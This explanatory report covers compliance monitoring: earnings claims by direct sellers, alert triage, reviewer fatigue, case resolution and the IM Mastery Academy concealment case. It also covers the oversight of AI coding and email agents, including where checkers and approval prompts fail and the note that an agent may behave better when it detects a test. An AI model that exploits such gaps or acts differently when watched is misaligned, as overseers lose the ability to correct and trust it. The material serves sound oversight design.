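*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats letting a coding agent run a forbidden action as 50 times as bad as a needless alert, so the agent should ask a person whenever the probability that an action is forbidden is above 1/50, or 2%. Turan had a language model score 125 agent actions that he had labelled by hand and had chosen mostly because they were hard to judge. The model couldn't pick out a group of actions that were safe enough to run without asking, so the best policy under that ratio was to send almost everything to a person. Turan acknowledges that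 he chose the 50-to-1 ratio and that a smaller one would give a different answer.

He also had the model judge the actions in the role of three reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of the 125 safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. For at least 42 actions, a flag would therefore be a false alarm to the pragmatic reviewer but correct to the cautious one. These reviewers were simulated, but real reviewers also differ in how much risk they accept, so a company should settle H centrally.

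### Casting the net wide on purpose

When checking an item takes little effort and a miss is serious, c / H is small, and the company should flag even items that are probably harmless. The ASA did this in its study *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026). UK rules say that, with a few exceptions, nobody who is, or seems to be, under 25 may play a significant role in alcohol or gambling ads. A model estimated the ages of people in 4,841 ads showing faces and flagged anyone who might be under 30. Experts then judged whether the person was or seemed under 25.

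The five extra years allow for errors in the model's estimates. As an invented example, suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years. With a cut-off at 25, the model would flag a 24-year-old only 60% of the time. Raising the cut-off to 30 would increase that to 93%, but the model would also flag 11% of 35-year-olds, up from less than 1%. An expert can quickly dismiss most of those false alarms.

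The ASA rated 1.7% of the ads with faces, or about 80 ads, as clear breaches. It rated a further 7.8% as possible breaches because some viewers might think a person in them was under 25. These rates probably overstate the problem across the two industries, because the ASA chose brands with links to youth culture and advertisers with earlier breaches. The rates could also miss some cases, because experts would not have seen an ad in which the model took a 23-year-old for 32. The ASA doesn't report how many ads the model flagged, so the model's precision is unknown.

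Anthropic's checker for coding agents also blocks broadly at first. A fast first stage has instructions to block when in doubt, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one blocked.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic measured the misses on only 52 real examples, so the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user.

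Both the ASA and Anthropic followed a broad first screen with a more careful review. The ASA used people for the review, and Anthropic used a model, which costs less and doesn't get tired.

### Reviewers who tire

A reviewer who has just dismissed 200 false alarms may not read the next flag properly, so every extra flag makes the others slightly less useful. The rule p × H > c leaves out this effect because it treats every review as equally good.

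Turan simulated this effect with his 125 actions. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of checks, called the capacity. After that, each check lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. Turan then varied the share of actions sent to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions missed at the best share | Dangerous actions missed if everything is sent |
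|---|---|---|---|
| 10 checks | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 checks | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 checks | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending everything to the reviewer was worse than sending about two-thirds. Turan acknowledges that this follows from his assumption about reviewer tiredness, and he had no human reviewers to test it on. The simulation is a useful warning that more review can make a system less safe, but it doesn't justify copying the 64% figure.

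In a related test, Anthropic paid 1,053 people to take part in what they understood to be a coding study and replaced one routine permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with tiredness, though testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. But even fresh testers missed about five in six, so Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes is far too optimistic. Tiredness explains only a small part of the failure, and most testers probably weren't reading the prompts to begin with.

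Anthropic has an interest in this result, which it used to justify making the automatic checker the default. The testers were working in a test environment, where they would have lost nothing if a command had destroyed a database. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Still, Anthropic's usage data support the general picture. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of agents' plans, so they evidently can say no when a question seems worth thinking about. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also found uninformative approval prompts in 31 of the 290 user reports it analysed. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains.

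People also respond to false alarms by switching the alarm off. In 80 of the same 290 reports, the agent's actions had gone through on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic found that 48% of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run any command, or rules nearly as broad.

People did much better in the study reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants with no background in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The 34 who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task, such as reading private messages.

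The conditions were far easier than in Anthropic's study. Participants saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and had good reason to keep reading because 7 of them were violations. Some of the remaining failures may have had causes other than inattention. Nearly nine in ten participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would find helpful.

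Yan's study also found that reducing false alarms did not by itself make people more careful. For another 44 participants, a model approved eight of the harmless actions, so they saw only ten prompts, seven of which were violations. This raised the precision of the prompts from 39% to 70%, but these participants blocked 54% of the violations, slightly less than the group that saw all 18 actions. Fewer prompts may help more over a working day, since a session of 18 actions is too short to tire anyone.

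### When the monitor is usually right

An accurate monitor creates a different problem, because reviewers come to trust it too much. If nine out of ten flags are real, they will start to confirm flags without checking, and the one flagged seller in ten who did nothing wrong will get a warning. Reviewers will also stop looking at what the monitor has cleared, because they have found nothing there before.

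Researchers call this automation complacency. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review the evidence on it and apply that evidence to AI agents. They start from psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when the system fails and they have to step in. They also cite recent findings that experienced developers who supervise coding agents tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

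Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from people who use AI to write or code, not from people who review flags all day. But the mechanism seems likely to apply to reviewers too. A reviewer who only ever confirms the monitor's verdicts on earnings claims will get little practice at spotting those claims without help.

Leigh Coney, a consultant, explains in RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026) why companies are slow to notice violations that their monitors miss. People complain about false alarms, so the company fixes them, but nobody complains when the monitor wrongly clears a violation. The violation turns up weeks later in another department, perhaps as a disputed payment, and nobody can trace it to a recorded decision. Coney offers no data for this, but Raymond James's preoccupation with false positives fits the explanation.

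Complacency also distorts the company's figures. If the supplement company's reviewers overturned 5% of the monitor's verdicts in January and none in June, the monitor may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. The company couldn't tell which from the overturn rate alone.

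## From an alert to a resolved case

When a reviewer confirms a flag, the post is still online and people are still reading it. Someone has to get it corrected or removed, which usually takes far longer than the review.

Suppose a seller named Dana publishes one of the posts from the earlier test on a Monday morning: "I make $6,000 a month from my phone. You can too!" Her company's monitor flags it that night.

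### Scoring, saving and deciding

The monitor gives each flag a severity score based on how much harm the flagged conduct could do. This score and the probability of a violation determine the order of the queue.

The company might base the score on how much a reader could lose, how many people are seeing the post now, and whether the seller has had a warning before. Dana's post promises a large income, but only 300 people have seen it and this is her first violation, so it gets a medium score. The score should also rise while a flag waits. Otherwise, new cases will keep pushing a mild one back and nobody will read it.

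The company already saved a dated copy of the post during the collection stage. Before contacting Dana, it should also save the comments, where she may have repeated the claim to people who asked about it.

The company should then add each step to the record as it happens. In BBB National Programs' *DSSRC Administrative Closure #225*, a 2022 case about nine posts, the company sent DSSRC a spreadsheet of what it had done about each post, along with copies of its termination letters. A company that reconstructs such a record afterwards will take longer and probably get some of it wrong.

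A person then decides whether to dismiss the flag, ask for a correction, ask for removal or refer the case upwards. That person needs enough authority to refuse if Dana turns out to lead a team of 900 sellers and the sales director asks compliance to let the post go. Winston & Strawn, a law firm that represents direct sellers, advises companies in *FTC v. AdvoCare Enforcement Action Demonstrates Importance of Compliance Programs* to have a compliance team with "proven power to enforce" their policies.

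### Getting the claim taken down

The notice to Dana should quote the words at issue, name the rule, explain how to fix the problem and set a deadline. It should also tell her that adding "results not typical" won't be enough, or she may make that edit. SeneGence, the cosmetics company from the earlier example, includes advice on the particular post or a link to a training course with every notice, according to BBB National Programs. This kind of guidance suits sellers who copied a claim in good faith.

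It is easier to check that a post has been removed than that it has been adequately corrected. One SeneGence seller wrote, "I've travelled the world on incentive trips." She edited the post after the company contacted her, but SeneGence decided the edit was not enough and asked for another. DSSRC wanted the post removed or changed to say how many trips a typical seller earns and what a seller must do to qualify. The company had to review the same post at least twice, and the case closed before the seller had finished correcting it.

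Someone also has to check that the claim is gone. The watchdog group Truth in Advertising warned the direct selling company Nerium, later called Neora, about deceptive posts by its distributors. According to a timeline in *What You Should Know about USANA*, many of those posts were still online a year later, in May 2017, and the group collected more than 100 new examples. The checker should use an account with no connection to the seller, since Dana's friends might still see a post that strangers can't. A second check a few weeks later would catch a post she has put back.

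A company can satisfy a court without a perfect record. Kelley Drye's *Neora Prevails In Landmark Decision For Direct Selling Industry* reports that the judge in the FTC's case against Neora credited its "rigorous compliance program", and quoted FTC guidance that companies cannot monitor every claim. But even a good programme does not help someone who joined because of a post that should have come down a year earlier.

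If Dana ignores the notice, the company can discipline her. The company in the 2022 case suspended one seller until the post came down, and said it terminated anyone who refused to remove improper claims. Suspension is the better way to get a post removed, because Dana can get her account back by deleting the post. Once the company has terminated her, she has little reason to answer its emails.

Repeat offenders need a fixed scale of penalties, so that popular and obscure sellers get the same treatment. For example, a first violation might lead to a correction and training, a second within a year to a suspension, and a third to termination. A serious violation, such as claiming that a product cures cancer, could go straight to suspension. If a distributor posts the same text on four platforms, as Dana did, the company should count it as one violation because it was a single mistake.

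### How long a case takes

Gilliam estimates in Direct Selling News that a case takes a dozen hours, but he gives no data or breakdown. As chief executive of a monitoring vendor, he benefits from a high figure. The estimate is probably about five years old, because *The FTC is on the Warpath* (Gilliam, 2021) opens with almost the same paragraph.

At $40 an hour, spending 12 hours resolving a case costs $480, compared with $2 for a three-minute review of a flag. Even if Gilliam's figure is ten times too high, resolving the case costs 24 times as much as the review. A false alarm is therefore much more expensive if the first reviewer wrongly confirms it. Software can shorten the searching and the letter writing, but resolving the case still depends on Dana replying.

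Outside bodies set their own deadlines. DSSRC gives a company 15 business days to promise to drop or revise its claims, and the removal may come later. Under its published procedure, DSSRC may close an inquiry administratively on that promise, but few cases close this way. In 2025 it issued 51 case decisions and one administrative closure, according to BBB National Programs. SeneGence promised at once to remove its claims and still received a full decision.

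The FTC moved faster during the pandemic. In April 2020 it wrote to ten multi-level marketing companies about claims that their products could treat or prevent coronavirus, or that people who had lost work could earn good money. In one video, a speaker described teaching someone to earn "$1,730 literally in their first 10 days". The companies had 48 hours to report what they had done in response. In June the FTC (2020) gave six more companies the same deadline.

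If a letter lists five posts and each takes 12 hours to resolve, one person would need 60 hours, which is longer than the 48-hour deadline. But the companies only had to report specific actions by then, and a company could do that by contacting all five sellers and suspending those who didn't reply. The letters also said the claims "must immediately cease", so a company that reported contacting its sellers would still have had to make sure the claims stopped.

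A company has to set shorter deadlines than these for itself. For Dana's post, it might allow one working day to send the notice and give her three more to act.

### When the seller has left

A company can pressure Dana because she wants to keep her account and commissions, but it has no such leverage over someone who has stopped selling.

SeneGence ran into this problem with a LinkedIn post by an inactive seller that offered "financial freedom, friendships, and new confidence". The company asked the seller and LinkedIn to remove the post and gave DSSRC copies of the letters. The post was still public when DSSRC closed the case on 28 March 2025. DSSRC accepted the letters as evidence of good faith, noting that it had seen the same difficulty in earlier cases.

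SeneGence had removed four of the six claims in the inquiry, but not the LinkedIn post or the claim about incentive trips. A case can therefore be closed because the company has done what it reasonably could, even though readers can still see the claim. A company should record whether a case is closed separately from whether the claim is gone, because otherwise its figures won't distinguish the two.

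The 2022 case had even more of these posts. Six of the nine came from former sellers. Another was a YouTube video whose owner the company couldn't identify, so it complained to YouTube and contacted its former chief executive, who appeared in the video. DSSRC reports that companies now use platforms' reporting tools more, but the platform still decides what to do about a post.

The best time to ask a seller to delete old claims is before she leaves. A company could search her accounts and make the request when she resigns, while she still has a final commission to collect and a working email address.

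An agent's actions can also have effects after it is switched off. If the supplement company retires its email agent, the replies stay in customers' inboxes, and a refund the agent scheduled for Friday may still go out. When the company switches an agent off, it should cancel the agent's scheduled tasks and withdraw its passwords.

### Approval before release

The company could avoid most of this work by checking posts before anyone sees them.

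| | Approval before publication | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Every post waits, including the harmless ones | No post waits |
| Coverage | Only the posts that sellers submit | Only the posts that the company can find |
| Harm | A rejected claim reaches nobody | People read the claim until it comes down |

The delay alone rules out having a person approve every seller's post. If 100,000 sellers post once a day and each check takes three minutes, the company needs 5,000 hours of checks a day, or 625 full-time reviewers. Gilliam suggests a mobile app that checks a draft before the seller publishes it. The check would take seconds, but Dana controls her own Facebook account and can post without opening the app. The sellers who use it are probably the ones who already try to follow the rules. A library of approved posts has the same limit, because sellers can post without using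 it.

Approval suits agents better because the company's software sits between the agent and its tools. The email agent can issue refunds only through that software, so a check there can cover every refund. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommends requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly auditing whether that oversight still works.

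The company can review many other actions after the agent takes them, as long as it does so before they become permanent. When the agent changes a delivery address, the company can reverse the change until the warehouse ships the parcel. If parcels leave at 5 p.m., a review at 4 p.m. prevents almost as much harm as approval beforehand, without making customers wait. But a reply about blood pressure tablets becomes permanent as soon as the agent sends it.

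An approval step can also fail without anyone noticing. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes building a queue to hold decisions that only a person was supposed to make. An audit found that some scripts carried on when a required component was missing, so an action could go ahead without the person's approval, which engineers call failing open. Jarmak recommends removing each component in turn, in a contained copy of the system, and checking that a rejected action is blocked on every route.

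Even a working approval step depends on the person reading what they approve. Jarmak cites a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, in which interventions that made people think for themselves reduced overreliance on AI advice, but explanations did not. One way to prompt that thinking is to ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's. The most effective interventions were also the least popular. The supplement company could ask "Which earlier refunds are on this order?" instead of "Approve this refund?" It should ask such questions only about consequential actions, because people who see a question 200 times a day will type anything to get past it.

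### Seven responses to an agent's violation

Suppose the monitor finds that the supplement company's agent has told a customer she can stop taking her blood pressure tablets after a month. The company could respond in seven ways, but none would fully resolve the case.

| Response | What the company does | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Saves the trace and the versions of the model and rules | The agent carries on |
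| Warn | Adds "never advise on medicines" to the agent's instructions | The agent can still send such advice |
| Block the action | Stops draft replies about giving up a medicine | The monitor may miss some drafts |
| Pause the agent | Sends incoming messages to staff | Customers wait longer |
| Revoke access | Withdraws the agent's permission to send email | Earlier messages stay in inboxes |
| Undo the effect | Cancels any supplement that the agent added to her order | She may still believe the advice |
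| Tell those harmed | Phones her and anyone else who received similar advice | It can't reverse harm she has already suffered |

The table lists the responses roughly from mildest to most demanding, but the company should not work through them in that order. This customer might stop taking her tablets today, so someone should phone her before anyone investigates the cause.

An agent operator can also carry out this last response much better than a direct selling company can. Neither the SeneGence record nor the 2022 case includes any mention of telling the people who had read the posts, and the companies probably couldn't have identified most of them. The email agent's operator has every recipient's address, so it can tell them all.

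Warnings take little effort to write and are easy to overrate. Jarmak points out that a warning in a prompt takes away none of an agent's capabilities, and discusses an incident in which the same failure could reach both the live data and the data needed to restore it. If the agent must not delete customer records, the company should remove its permission to delete them. The company should also keep a backup that the agent's account can't reach, or it may have nothing to restore from after a mistake.

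A pause needs clear limits. If the agent keeps working while a person considers a refund, it may tell the customer the money is on its way before the person refuses the request. If every agent stops, one doubtful refund holds up thousands of ordinary replies. Jarmak therefore advises operators to specify what stops, what the agent may not do in the meantime and what allows it to resume. Approvals should also expire. If a person approves a $40 refund on Monday and the agent tries to issue $90 on Wednesday, it needs a new approval.

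### From alert rates to queues and owners

A company can set a realistic response time only if it knows how many alerts to expect. Jarmak recommends converting a monitor's error rates into an expected number of cases, using the operator's own volume of actions and base rate.

The supplement company can do this calculation with the figures from earlier sections: 200,000 conversations a month, a 2% base rate, 65% recall and a 4.1% false positive rate.

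- Correct flags: 4,000 × 0.65 = 2,600
- False alarms: 196,000 × 0.041 = about 8,040
- Total: about 10,640 a month, or 355 a day

At three minutes each, the flags take almost 18 hours a day to review. If the company's reviewers can handle only 300 a day, the backlog grows by 55 a day. After 30 days it reaches about 1,650 flags, so a new one waits five and a half days for review. By then, the company could keep a promise to respond within an hour only for flags it reviewed ahead of the others.

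The correct flags, about 87 a day, create more work. To resolve them, the company would need 130 people working full time at Gilliam's 12 hours each, or three at 15 minutes each. Agent cases should be quicker because nobody has to find the seller, send a notice and wait for a reply, but the company should time its own cases before it hires anyone.

Raising the cut-off would shorten the queue but miss more violations. Spreading the reviewers across every conversation may be worse. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) in which sending people only selected cases improved detection by about 15% over having them review every case, at a false positive rate of 1%. The agents in that experiment were misbehaving covertly in an artificial setting, so the size of the gain may not carry over to customer email.

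The supplement company might assign its cases as follows. The names and times are invented, and the times should change if the queue calculation shows that nobody can meet them.

| Severity | Example | Response time | Named owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The agent sends a customer's medical details to a stranger | 15 minutes, day or night | Helen Marsh, security lead |
| High | The agent advises someone to stop a medicine | 1 hour, day or night | Tomasz Wolski, head of customer care |
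| Medium | The agent says that turmeric cures arthritis | 1 working day | Ann Okoro, compliance manager |
| Low | The agent refunds $5 too much | 1 week | Luis Ferrer, refunds manager |

Helen Marsh can't respond while she is asleep, so the two most urgent rows also need deputies. Software should suspend the agent's email access while it tries to reach one of them.

The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells monitoring tools, sorts alerts by type instead. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends automated investigation for performance problems, human review for unusual behaviour and immediate escalation for anything relevant to security. AWS warns that treating every anomaly as equally urgent leads teams to ignore real problems. Sorting by type helps when there is no single violation to score, for example when an agent starts issuing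 twice as many refunds, each within the limit.

Under Jarmak's test, an owner named in a table must be able to reject the action, ask for more evidence, narrow what the agent may do or let it resume. That takes authority, access to the evidence, working tools and enough time. If Ann Okoro can see a disease claim but has to ask an engineer to stop the agent, she will get the blame for a decision she can't carry out. The company can check whether she can stop the agent herself by sending a real rejection through the system from her own account, since an administrator's account may have permissions that hers lacks.

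This problem is probably common. Jarmak cites a 2022 study of 41 government policies on human oversight of automated decisions, which concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. Code and refunds are easier to inspect than many government decisions, but the study is a good reason to run the test.

The alert should make the decision easy. Jarmak's own alerts include what is at stake, a question the owner can answer in one line, the options, a recommendation and the reason the system can't decide. For the disease claim, the question might be "Stop the agent from discussing turmeric until we correct its instructions?" Jarmak has not measured whether this format saves time or catches more errors.

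### Punishment and deterrence

Penalties can deter a seller who expects to lose more than she gains. Suppose an exaggerated post would bring Dana an extra $200, and a suspension would cost her $3,000. If she thinks only about money, the threat deters her when her chance of being caught and suspended is above 200/3,000, or about 7%.

Most sellers have much less to lose, judging by the income disclosure statements that Truth in Advertising analysed. If a suspension would cost a seller only $300, the chance of suspension would have to exceed 67% to outweigh the same $200. Fines and dismissal are therefore probably better at deterring team leaders than ordinary sellers, for whom clear notices and training may matter more. DSSRC's figures don't show whether sellers make fewer claims after a company punishes someone.

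An agent may not respond to penalties. It earns no commission, and pausing one copy does not change the model that the other copies run on. The next conversation usually starts with no memory of the pause. Adding "we will shut you down if you break this rule" to the prompt might change the agent's replies, as any text in a prompt can. But the threat would be working as an instruction, and the company would have to test it like any other instruction. The test prompts should not reveal that they are a test, since an agent might behave better when it detects one. As a precaution against this, Jarmak removes words about evaluation from test prompts.

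Training a model on examples of its violations could make it less likely to repeat them. This changes the model directly, so it doesn't rely on the threat of a penalty.

Deterrence still works on the people around the agent. A supplier can lose money under its contract if its agent issues wrong refunds, and a manager can face discipline for switching off the approval step to save time. As with Ann Okoro, these penalties are fair only if the supplier or manager controlled what went wrong.

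The company should also restore an agent's permissions gradually, based on how the agent performs while a person approves each action. A suspended seller can get her account back by deleting a post and promising to behave, but the company has no reason to rely on an agent's promise. Jarmak recommends keeping a separate performance record for each kind of action, because hundreds of correct address changes are no evidence that the agent handles refunds properly.

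The company needs a large number of cases. If one refund in 100 were wrong, 300 refunds in a row would still all be correct about 5% of the time (0.99^300). So 300 correct refunds are fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but they can't show that it is below 1 in 10,000. The company may never collect enough evidence about the rarest and worst mistakes, so Jarmak would permanently keep human approval for actions that could lead to them.

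### One fault in every copy

If 40 sellers post the same misleading graphic, the company has to send 40 notices and check 40 posts, but if 50 copies of an agent use the same misleading instruction, it can correct the instruction once. So when an agent commits a violation, its owner should find out whether the cause is in something all the copies use before treating the case as a single mistake.

The same connection also spreads faults. Suppose the company updates the refund instructions at 9 a.m. and accidentally removes the check for earlier refunds. The 50 copies handle about 280 conversations an hour, and in 14 of those a customer who has already had a refund asks for another. By 3 p.m. the agents could have paid 84 refunds twice. No seller could spread a mistake through a whole sales force that quickly, although a popular team leader might come closest.

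Scoring the severity of each case separately would hide this. Each $40 refund is a low-severity case with a week to respond, and several reviewers might each close a few without seeing the pattern. The monitor should group cases by the versions of the model, instructions and tools involved, and score the group. AWS similarly recommends showing anomalies alongside recent changes to the model or its configuration. A cluster that starts just after an update strongly suggests that the update caused it, though an unusual batch of customer messages could also be the cause.

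The company can limit the damage by giving an update to a few copies first. If only two of the 50 had received the new instructions, they would have paid about three refunds twice by 3 p.m. But three errors are easier to miss than 84, so someone has to watch those two copies more closely than usual.

Correcting the instructions only prevents new errors, so the company still has to search its traces for every duplicate refund since 9 a.m. and decide what to do about the money. It should release the correction to a few copies of the agent first, because a rushed fix can introduce another fault. An agent's good record applies only to the version that produced it, so after a significant change the company should again review the affected actions more closely.

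## How sellers avoid detection, and what agents do

A company that punishes sellers also teaches them which posts get caught. Dana, the seller with the $6,000 claim, might stop making earnings claims after her notice, or she might keep making them where the company doesn't monitor. Either way, the company would record one fewer violation.

### Four ways to keep a claim out of sight

The main forms of evasion differ in what the seller changes and in which part of the monitoring they defeat. The examples here are invented.

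| What changes | Example | What can still find it |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | "A second salary" instead of "full-time income" | A reviewer who judges what the post means |
| The brand | An earnings claim that never names the company | A watch list of sellers' accounts |
| The audience | A claim made only in a private group | An observer, or a member who complains |
| The form | A story about a friend's new house, with no figures | A reviewer who asks what a reader would conclude |

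A post in any of these forms can be innocent. The friend may really have a new house, and a seller may write "a second salary" because the person who recruited her says it. Evasion means the seller knows the rule and is trying to hide a claim from whoever enforces it. A single post rarely shows whether she is doing that. The claim needs correcting whatever the motive, but the motive affects the penalty, and training won't help a seller who already understands the rule.

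### Posts that leave out the company's name

The trade press calls posts that don't name a brand "silent" claims. Gilliam describes a wellness influencer who once identified herself as a supplement seller and now writes about "life-changing gut health" without naming a product. Poel describes a former seller of a financial product who shares income screenshots without links or tags. Both argue that regulators now look more at who wrote a post than at its content, and both work for a firm that sells that kind of monitoring.

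Gilliam and Poel offer little evidence. Gilliam mentions three cases and names none of the companies. In one, the "Danish Gaming Commission" linked misleading investment advice to a direct selling company, although a gambling regulator would be an unusual place to take a complaint about investments. In another, Truth in Advertising traced unbranded claims to sellers through their older posts. In the third, a company's leaders told sellers not to mention its name online, and the instruction became evidence against the company. This case closely resembles IM Mastery Academy, and Gilliam's article appeared 18 days after the FTC submitted that company's internal messages to a court. Neither Gilliam nor Poel cites a ruling that makes a company responsible for everything its known sellers post.

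The weakness they describe is real, though, and an example shows how much it can distort the results. Suppose 1,000 sellers write 30,000 posts a month, 300 of which contain prohibited claims. The company's name appears in 3,000 of the posts, including 240 of the violations. A monitor that checks only those 3,000 posts, with the 65% recall from the ASA's alcohol trial, catches 156 violations. The sellers then learn to leave out the name, until only 30 of the 300 violations include it. The monitor now catches about 20, so the company records an 87% fall in violations even though sellers still post 300 a month.

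A watch list would fix this. If the monitor reads all 30,000 posts, it catches 195 violations, whether or not they name the company. But it also raises about 1,200 false alarms, mostly on posts about holidays and children, compared with about 110 when it checks only posts that name the company. Precision falls from 58% to 14%. Sellers may also reasonably object to their company reading all their posts about their families.

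An unbranded claim recruits nobody unless interested readers can find out what the seller is selling, so the post or the seller's profile will probably contain a link or an invitation to send a message. The company can narrow its search by having reviewers start with posts where either is present.

### IM Mastery Academy

IM Mastery Academy sold training in financial trading for up to $400 a month and paid its sellers to recruit others. It was first called iMarketsLive and most recently IYOVIA. Truth in Advertising's *IM Mastery Academy 'Ringleaders' Settle Government Charges* (2025) dates the dispute over its earnings claims to the summer of 2018, when the watchdog group first warned consumers about them. The company's chief operating officer agreed that unrealistic income claims were "not good" and said all its sellers would get training. A year later, the group easily found more than 200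 new claims. The company's own disclosure shows that 95% of its distributors averaged less than $300 in 2018, before expenses.

The group complained to DSSRC in December 2019. In September 2020 DSSRC closed its inquiry, acknowledging the company's efforts to remove the claims promptly.

In the same month, the company introduced a rule that sellers must not tag it in any social media post or use its hashtags. *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), filed by the FTC and the State of Nevada, quotes the internal messages. A compliance employee gave the instruction on 7 September to a group of 290 people, including executives and top sellers. The idea had come up in a group chat that June, after the FTC acted against another training business. Alex Morton, a top seller, supported it as a way of "staying under the radar". A member of the compliance staff added that some sellers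 had never received a citation because they "never tag the company in posts". The company later disciplined sellers who used its name.

In other messages, sellers discussed showing earnings claims only to followers they had chosen. When one seller worried about a sales video, another, Matthew Rosa, suggested restricting it to people who had the link, because Truth in Advertising "can't find what they can't find".

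A company that wanted to stop deceptive earnings claims would have wanted its name in the posts, because its own staff used the name to find them. The naming rule could have an innocent explanation, since many companies restrict how sellers use their brand, and a compliance employee told one seller that regulators frowned on tagging. But as the FTC points out, naming the company is legal, unlike making deceptive earnings claims.

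Its staff found many of them. The company told a payment processor in 2021 that a third violation meant termination, but the motion lists 22 highly paid sellers who kept earning commissions after three or more recorded violations for earnings claims. Together they earned over $249 million from the company, and one had 17 violations on file. In 2019 a compliance manager complained to the chief operating officer that most suspensions were being reversed. A better monitor would have changed little here, because the people who received its results had reasons to ignore them. Most of the concealment was aimed at the FTC and the watchdog group.

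All of this is the plaintiffs' account. The messages are exhibits, but the FTC and Nevada chose which ones to quote, and no trial has tested their interpretation. In their May 2025 complaint, they alleged that the business had used false or baseless earnings claims and caused more than $1.2 billion in harm worldwide since 2018. They also alleged that Morton, Rosa and another top seller, Jason Brown, had told others how to make such claims without being detected. In August 2025 the court issued a preliminary injunction against chief executive Chris Terry, his wife and co-owner Isis Terry, and three companies. A judge can order a preliminary injunction before deciding who is right. In November the court added an asset freeze and put a receiver in charge.

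All ten defendants then settled or had already done so:

| Defendants | Judgment | Amount to be paid |
|---|---|---|
| Brown, Rosa and their company | $36 million | $2.5 million |
| Morton | $76.2 million | $10 million |
| Brandon Boyd, a seller and instructor | $6.3 million | $500,000 |
| The Terrys and three companies | $795.8 million | Assets worth nearly $90 million |

The rest of each judgment is suspended unless the defendants lied about their finances. The last settlement was announced on 13 May 2026 (Madigan, 2026). According to the FTC, the proposed order bans the Terrys and their companies from selling trading training or investment opportunities, and requires them to have a reasonable basis for any earnings claim. The order needed a judge's signature to take effect.

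This sequence suggests that the removal of listed posts is not enough to show that enforcement worked. DSSRC closed its case after the company removed the claims it had raised, but Truth in Advertising went on collecting dozens of new ones. In June 2021, nine months after the case closed, Terry himself wrote to top sellers that he was "mortified" by the lifestyle claims on their accounts.

### Fewer claims or different words

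DSSRC's figures raise the same doubt about the whole industry. In 2025, DSSRC again found a marked drop in claims of "financial freedom" and "financial independence", according to BBB National Programs. The most common earnings claim was a "full-time income".

This could be real progress. Companies have had DSSRC's list of high-risk phrases since 2020, and many may have trained their sellers and cleaned up old posts. If use of "financial freedom" fell faster than use of other phrases, "full-time income" could have become the most common claim without more sellers using it.

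It could also be substitution, with sellers making the same promise in other words. Invented counts show how both explanations fit what DSSRC reported:

| | Year before | After real improvement | After substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Financial freedom" | 400 | 150 | 150 |
| "Full-time income" | 300 | 290 | 480 |
| All other earnings claims | 300 | 260 | 370 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |

By the end of 2024, DSSRC was treating "full-time income" as prohibited and "financial freedom" as only high-risk. A seller who had studied the rules would be unlikely to switch from "financial freedom" to "full-time income", so this counts against deliberate evasion. If sellers did switch, they had probably heard that "financial freedom" was forbidden and picked another phrase without checking.

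DSSRC found more posts about income and business opportunities in 2025 than in 2024, but it also examined more web addresses, so the overall count doesn't settle the question. Sellers also still promise "financial freedom." BBB National Programs still uses it as the example of the broad promises behind most earnings inquiries, and most of the Herbalife posts in the case that closed in February 2026 offered it.

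To tell the explanations apart, DSSRC would need to follow the same group of sellers from year to year, take a random sample of their posts, and have reviewers label each post by what it promises rather than by its wording. The share of posts that promise an income will fall if sellers are improving and stay level if they are only changing words. DSSRC should count posts by the date they were written, since deleting posts from 2019 lowers the total without changing what sellers write today. It should also keep the search terms fixed, or report results for the old and new terms separately.

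A single company could run a better test by adding a phrase to its forbidden list for a randomly chosen half of its sales teams, three months before telling the rest. If the phrase becomes rarer among those teams but the share of posts with any earnings claim is the same in both groups, the rule has changed only the wording. Sellers in different teams talk to each other, so the measured difference would probably be smaller than the rule's real effect.

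### Business on unapproved apps

Financial regulators have dealt with private channels more directly. US brokers must keep their staff's business messages, so a business conversation on a personal phone can break the rules whatever it contains. In December 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, fined J.P. Morgan Securities $125 million for failing to keep business messages that employees had sent by text, WhatsApp and personal email. The firm admitted the facts. Senior supervisors responsible for enforcing the policy had used the same channels.

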